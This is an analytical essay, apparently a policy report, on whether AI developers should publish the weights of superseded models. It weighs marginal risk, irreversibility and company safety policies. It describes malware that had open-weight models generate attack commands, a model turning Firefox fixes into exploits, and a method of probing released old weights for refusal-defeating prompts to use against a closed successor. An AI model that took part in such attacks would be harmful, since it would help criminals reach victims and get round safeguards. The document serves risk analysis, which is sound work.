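The release on day 200 looks safe because C matches A at everything. Suppose instead that C matches A in general ability but not in hacking, and that open-weight models take six to seven months to catch up in hacking, as Epoch AI estimates. They would match A's hacking ability between about day 180 and day 215, so a release on day 200 might still give attackers new hacking capabilities.

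Sometimes an open-weight model catches up with a frontier model before the developer releases a successor. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1's overall score on 4 November 2026, five days before Anthropic released Fable 5.2, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. The overall score doesn't show how the two models compare at hacking or biology.

### What developers have done with their older weights

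In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that generates text, but held back the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive writing. It published a version with 124 million parameters that month, larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Two researchers at Brown University had already published a replica of the full model, so the November release probably added little to what was available. OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was still the company's newest language model, so its release is a precedent for delaying publication while watching for harm rather than for publishing a model after replacing it.

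Elon Musk's company xAI has come closer to a policy of publishing superseded models. It released the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024. According to People Matters and Jiang, in *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, it published Grok 2.5 in August 2025, and Musk described that model as "our best model last year" and said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. xAI had already released Grok 4 when it published Grok 2.5.

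The promise to open-source Grok 3 came due in February 2026. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reports that Musk answered "Yes" that month when asked whether xAI would still publish the model. xAI seems not to have done so. 0dev's *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a summary of a Reddit discussion, describes the model as still unreleased a year after the promise. That is weak evidence by itself, but lists of xAI's public repositories from late 2026 include weights for the two earlier models and none for Grok 3.

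Releasing Grok 3's weights on schedule would probably have added little general capability. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, scores 148 on Epoch AI's index, while Grok 3's successor, Grok 4, scores 147. The index doesn't measure hacking or biology separately, so it can't show whether Grok 3 would have added risk in either.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, announced in August 2026 that it would delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it needed the time to test and strengthen its safety controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows nearly any use. Two weeks may be enough to find an obvious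 fault in a model, but it gives defenders little time to fix the software that the model could attack.

Anthropic keeps the weights of its old models but does not publish them. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists, partly because researchers still have much to learn from past models. Anthropic retires models from service because the cost of keeping them available grows roughly in line with their number.

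Anthropic describes its commitment to preserve model weights as a way to keep the option of making past models available again, but the commitment includes no promise to publish any weights. Anthropic was also exploring whether to keep a few models available to the public after retirement. Doing that through its own service would let scientists repeat old experiments while Anthropic kept its safeguards in place. Preservation alone doesn't help outside scientists, because they can't use weights that only the company can access.

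### Misuse after release

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware called LAMEHUG, which attackers had emailed to government officials. The malware sent written instructions to an open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Coder, and ran the commands it returned to collect information and documents from the victim's computer. CERT-UA attributed the campaign with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. The evidence that the attackers used the model is stronger, because the instructions were in the malware's code. But the commands were routine, and a competent programmer could have written them in advance, so the case is evidence of misuse but not of much marginal risk.

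A month later the security company ESET reported PromptLock, a program that used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to write code for stealing and encrypting a victim's files. OpenAI had published the model's weights three weeks earlier. Researchers at New York University had built PromptLock as a prototype for a study, though it initially looked like the first ransomware to run on a language model. Finding malicious code that uses an open-weight model is therefore not enough to show that criminals are using the model.

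Neither case is as strong as the evidence on abusive images that Kapoor and colleagues reviewed, partly because text and code rarely carry traces of the model that produced them.

More recent tests show what attackers could do with released weights. When Firefox's developers fix a security flaw in the browser, the corrected code can become public before users receive the update. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Each exploit needed only one click from the victim. This was a research exercise, but anyone with the weights and enough computing power could attempt the same.

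Defenders use open-weight models too. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face, which hosts many of these models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says the benefit is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, but a hospital can't. The example supports Delangue's view that released weights can help defenders, but Hugging Face is a well-equipped AI company, so its experience is weak evidence of how hospitals would cope.

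The public record probably misses much of the misuse. The developer of a closed model can publish the misuse it finds in its logs. Nobody has such logs for a model on an attacker's own computer, and the victim of a phishing email or malware doesn't learn which model, if any, wrote it. The LAMEHUG malware was easier to identify because it contacted a copy of Qwen hosted by Hugging Face. If the attackers had used a private copy to write the commands beforehand, investigators might have found only ordinary malware. A count of known incidents will therefore tend to make closed models look more misused than open-weight ones.

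A lack of reports is reassuring only to the extent that misuse would be likely to come to light. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an analyst thinks it 50% likely that someone has seriously misused a released model. A lack of reports should lower that estimate to about 9% if such misuse would become public 90% of the time, but only to about 47% if it would become public 10% of the time.

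A developer's logs from when a superseded model was still closed can show which kinds of misuse people were interested in, but not what they would have achieved without the safeguards.

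## The arguments from irreversibility and shifting baselines

Tests and incident reports describe what people can do with a model today, but published weights remain available as tools, computing costs and knowledge of the model change. A release that adds little risk at first could therefore add more later.

### Why permanence favours waiting

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for the AI safety organization Concordia AI and the GLM developer Z.ai. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter that supports openness, also concedes that modified copies of a released model are hard to trace or reverse.

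A developer who waits keeps both choices and may learn something in the meantime. Suppose, using invented numbers, that publishing a superseded model would bring a benefit of 1 a year for two years, but there is a 2% chance that the model is dangerous and its release would cause 80 in harm. Releasing it now is worth 2 − 0.02 × 80 = 0.4 on average, so the release looks worthwhile. If the developer instead studies the model for a year and releases it only if it is safe, it has a 98% chance of getting one year of benefit, which is worth 0.98 on average. Waiting is worth more in this example because it avoids an expected harm of 1.6 while giving up about one year of benefit.

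This assumes that a year of study is certain to reveal the danger. If the study would miss it half the time, waiting is worth only 0.19, and releasing now is better. With these numbers, the study has to catch the danger at least 63% of the time for waiting to be the better choice. A developer that waits without learning anything postpones the harm and loses a year of benefit.

The developer of a superseded model may have done much of this learning while the model was in service. If that experience has cut the chance of danger to below about 1.3%, releasing now is better than waiting, even if another year of study would certainly reveal any danger. Tse and colleagues nevertheless advise developers to test again, rather than rely on an earlier assessment, whenever the tools, the training methods or the form of release change, and publishing the weights of a closed model changes the form of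 release.

### When an equal model is already out

A defender of the marginal test would object to the figure of 80. If people can already download an equally capable model, much of that harm could happen anyway. Suppose the release adds only a quarter of the 80, or 20. Releasing now is then worth 2 − 0.02 × 20 = 1.6, while waiting is still worth 0.98.

But, as NTIA recognized, the other model may already provide most of the benefit too. If the benefit of the release also falls to a quarter, releasing now is worth 0.1 and waiting is worth 0.245. Reducing the harm and the benefit in the same proportion can't change which choice is better.

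| Invented case | Release now | Wait a year, release if safe |
|---|---|---|
| No equal model is out | 0.4 | 0.98 |
| An equal model is out, and the release adds a quarter of the harm | 1.6 | 0.98 |
| The release also adds only a quarter of the benefit | 0.1 | 0.245 |

With the harm at a quarter, releasing now is better only if the release keeps more than about 39% of its original benefit. Keeping that much is more plausible for scientists repeating an experiment than for a business that wants any cheap and capable model.

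The harm may not fall as far as a quarter, either. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains why a second model of equal ability can still help attackers. Some attackers may not know that the first model can do what they want, and may try a better-known one instead. Others may find the first model hard to run or to fit into their existing tools. Attackers may also be able to do more harm by combining two models with different strengths than by using either alone. Williams and colleagues were writing about companies that loosen the safeguards on closed models. Switching between open-weight models is probably easier, which would weaken the second reason, but the other two apply just as well.

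Attackers may also be able to use a superseded model to find weaknesses in its successor. Developers often reuse data and training methods, so the two models may share weaknesses. Someone with the old weights could search for prompts that defeat the old model's refusals, unobserved and for as long as they liked, and then try those prompts on the closed successor. How often this would work depends on how much the developer changed between the models. A rival's open-weight model would be less useful for finding the successor's weaknesses, so releasing the old weights can add this risk even when better open-weight models are available.

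### Which baseline to use

Counting only a quarter of the harm makes sense if other companies' AI models belong in the baseline. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, contrast this post-AI baseline with a pre-AI baseline, such as a world with only the technology of 2023. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the policies were inconsistent about which baseline to use. They share Wallace and colleagues' worry that small increases in risk could add up under a post-AI baseline.

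Suppose developers accept any release that raises the risk by no more than 5% over that from models already released. After ten such releases, each measured against the one before, the risk could be 63% higher than at the start, even though everyone followed the rule. A superseded model adds to this increase if it is slightly ahead of the best open-weight model, even if its developer believes the two are level. If it only equals the best open-weight model, the baseline stays the same.

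A pre-AI baseline has the opposite fault of attributing to a release harm that other models already make possible, so using it could block a release that wouldn't change the risk. It still helps judge whether the total risk has become too high, which a post-AI baseline can't show. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. That preparation is harder with open weights, because stopping new releases doesn't remove the copies people already have.

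Some critics reject marginal risk altogether, as an excuse for doing what everyone else does. They argue that if two laboratories each have a 1% chance a month of leaking a pandemic pathogen, the carelessness of one does not excuse the other. That is true, but marginal reasoning leads to the same conclusion, because the second laboratory raises the monthly chance of at least one leak from 1% to 1.99%, nearly as much as the first adds. Two equally capable open-weight models are different because an attacker who already has one gains less from the other.

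The critics also argue that because only a few companies build frontier models, each company's share of the total risk can't be very small. This holds if the risks are small and independent, but large risks overlap. Suppose each of three companies has an 80% chance of building a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and the first such system has a 90% chance of causing one. The total risk is 89.3% with three companies and 86.4% with two, so the third adds only 2.9 percentage points. This answers the critics' arithmetic, but it also shows that a small marginal risk doesn't mean the total risk is small. The critics' best point is that a company that takes its competitors' behaviour as given never considers what the companies could achieve by all holding back.

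### What company policies allow

By October 2025, thirteen developers had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, had clauses that compared a model's risk with that of competitors' models. Most of these clauses concern safeguards on closed models or protection against theft, but the same reasoning could support publishing weights.

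To use it properly, a company would need to establish that the competitor's model is dangerous enough to matter, that its safeguards are weaker, and that loosening its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. Competitors may keep their safeguards secret, and companies struggle to assess even their own models. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. These problems are smaller when the competitor's model is open-weight, since anyone can download and test it, but the effect on total risk remains hard to judge.

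Under Meta's framework of February 2025, a model reaches the "critical" level only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, this test would exclude both of two models that could each enable the same attack. Williams and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to the case of a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough. Each mine's owner could argue that its own conduct made no difference, yet some courts would hold all of them liable. Williams and colleagues did not attempt a full legal analysis, but they add that a company is more exposed to liability if it recognized a risk and later weakened its protections. A developer that publishes a model it once guarded could be in that position.

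Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework comes closest to addressing old models. It allows weaker security if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker protection, or if the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* is stricter. OpenAI may relax its safeguards in response to a competitor only if it rigorously confirms what the competitor has done, finds no meaningful increase in overall risk, announces the change, and keeps its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. OpenAI could hardly meet the last condition if it published the weights, because users could then remove most safeguards. OpenAI (2026) said in May that this framework remains the foundation of its approach.

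Anthropic has changed its policy more. Early versions committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), no longer commits the company to reduce its models' absolute risk to an acceptable level whatever others do. Anthropic reasons that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. In return, it promises to say when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if its own contribution is small. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve any risk report in which marginal risk is a major factor in the decision to go ahead.

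The policy requires a separate risk analysis when Anthropic deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. A superseded model would not meet that condition, so publishing its weights might not trigger an analysis. However, Anthropic recommends that developers of models able to help with chemical or biological weapons show that theft of the weights would not make catastrophic misuse significantly more likely. A company that guards an old model for this reason can't consistently treat publishing its weights as harmless, unless equally dangerous weights are already available.

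### Positions on open weights in 2026

The argument became political in July 2026, after Kimi K3 came close to matching the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) that the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs accused of copying American research by "distillation", or training on another model's outputs. The industry letter was written in response and had 235 signatories by 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Its supporters came to include Amazon, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX.

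The signatories argue that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one provider. They also say that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They want protections tied to demonstrated harms and oppose "premature restrictions". An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models.

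Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a statement that the company had never sought a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also disputes that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He fears that in biology, attackers may be able to weaponize a virus quickly, while a defense against it would take years. MacCarthy also wants open models tested and, in Tech Policy Press, calls a ban a terrible idea.

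In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues for waiting for a first warning before acting. He thinks governments resist preparing for disasters but react strongly once one begins, so acting early is worth the political difficulty only if the first warning would come too late. For hacking, he expects visible damage, perhaps billions of dollars' worth, followed quickly by a ban. For biological attacks, he reasons that AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack should come first. He admits that biological attacks are rare and AI progress is fast, so there might be no small attack before a large one. But he thinks AI would also make attempts more frequent, and that hacking alone would get people's attention.

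This is a reasonable argument about where to spend political effort, but it underrates irreversibility. A ban after the first attack would stop new releases, but it wouldn't remove the models already published, including the one used in the attack. The attack might also be an unclear warning, since investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse as evidence of safety, and argues that waiting for clear harm could have serious consequences.

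Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), says that open frontier models are unsafe and that nothing can fix this. But he accepts that someone who takes advanced AI seriously can still support openness up to a threshold, set in absolute terms or relative to the best closed models. He expects open models to match the hacking ability of Claude Mythos within about a year. By then, he writes, people will either have fixed enough software flaws or will have to live with the damage.

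Other proposals fall between unrestricted release and withholding the weights entirely. Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on demonstrated safety. For models above a danger threshold, they suggest letting only vetted researchers download the weights, as some medical databases do with their data, or providing controlled environments where researchers can work with a model without getting its weights. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) includes staged release among its recommended controls. Tse and colleagues give Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an example. Vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access through a service followed, and the weights were released last.

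### What these positions imply for superseded models

Hardly anyone in this debate addresses superseded models directly. Tse and colleagues come closest by matching precautions to a model's distance from the closed frontier. They call for outside audits of models beyond that frontier, standard tests for models level with it, and only simplified evaluation for models well below it. Many superseded models would therefore get only simplified evaluation, which would be a mistake if no open-weight model had caught up with them. Mowshowitz's relative threshold has the same weakness. Tse and colleagues partly guard against it by also asking developers to compare each release with existing tools.

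Amodei's condition is absolute, so an old model with dangerous capabilities fails it even after a competitor publishes an equally capable one. On that view, Anthropic should keep such a model closed even when releasing it would add little risk, though the company's Responsible Scaling Policy leaves more room for arguments about marginal risk.

The industry letter supports releasing old models more strongly on some grounds than on others. Customers who built products on a model lose part of that work when the developer retires the model, and published weights would let them keep it. But an old model is less useful to defenders if attackers have newer ones. Signing the letter also doesn't commit OpenAI or Google to publishing anything. As for competition with China, an American model that trails the best Chinese open-weight models adds little risk, but for the same reason few people would choose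 it over them.

Restricted access suits old models well, because scientists can repeat experiments without everyone else having the weights. Mowshowitz favours letting researchers examine a model's internals without posting the weights online. The developer can end such access if it discovers a danger, so this approach provides some of the benefits of release immediately while keeping much of the value of waiting. Letting researchers download the weights is riskier, since one leak makes the release permanent, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA.

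The AI Kill Switch Act, which US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in summer 2026, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down a model or cut off customers in a crisis. Mowshowitz notes that the bill leaves out open-weight models, which can't have such a switch. If it passed in that form, a company could be required to keep a shutdown mechanism for an old model while selling access to it, yet remain free to publish the weights, after which no one could shut the model down.
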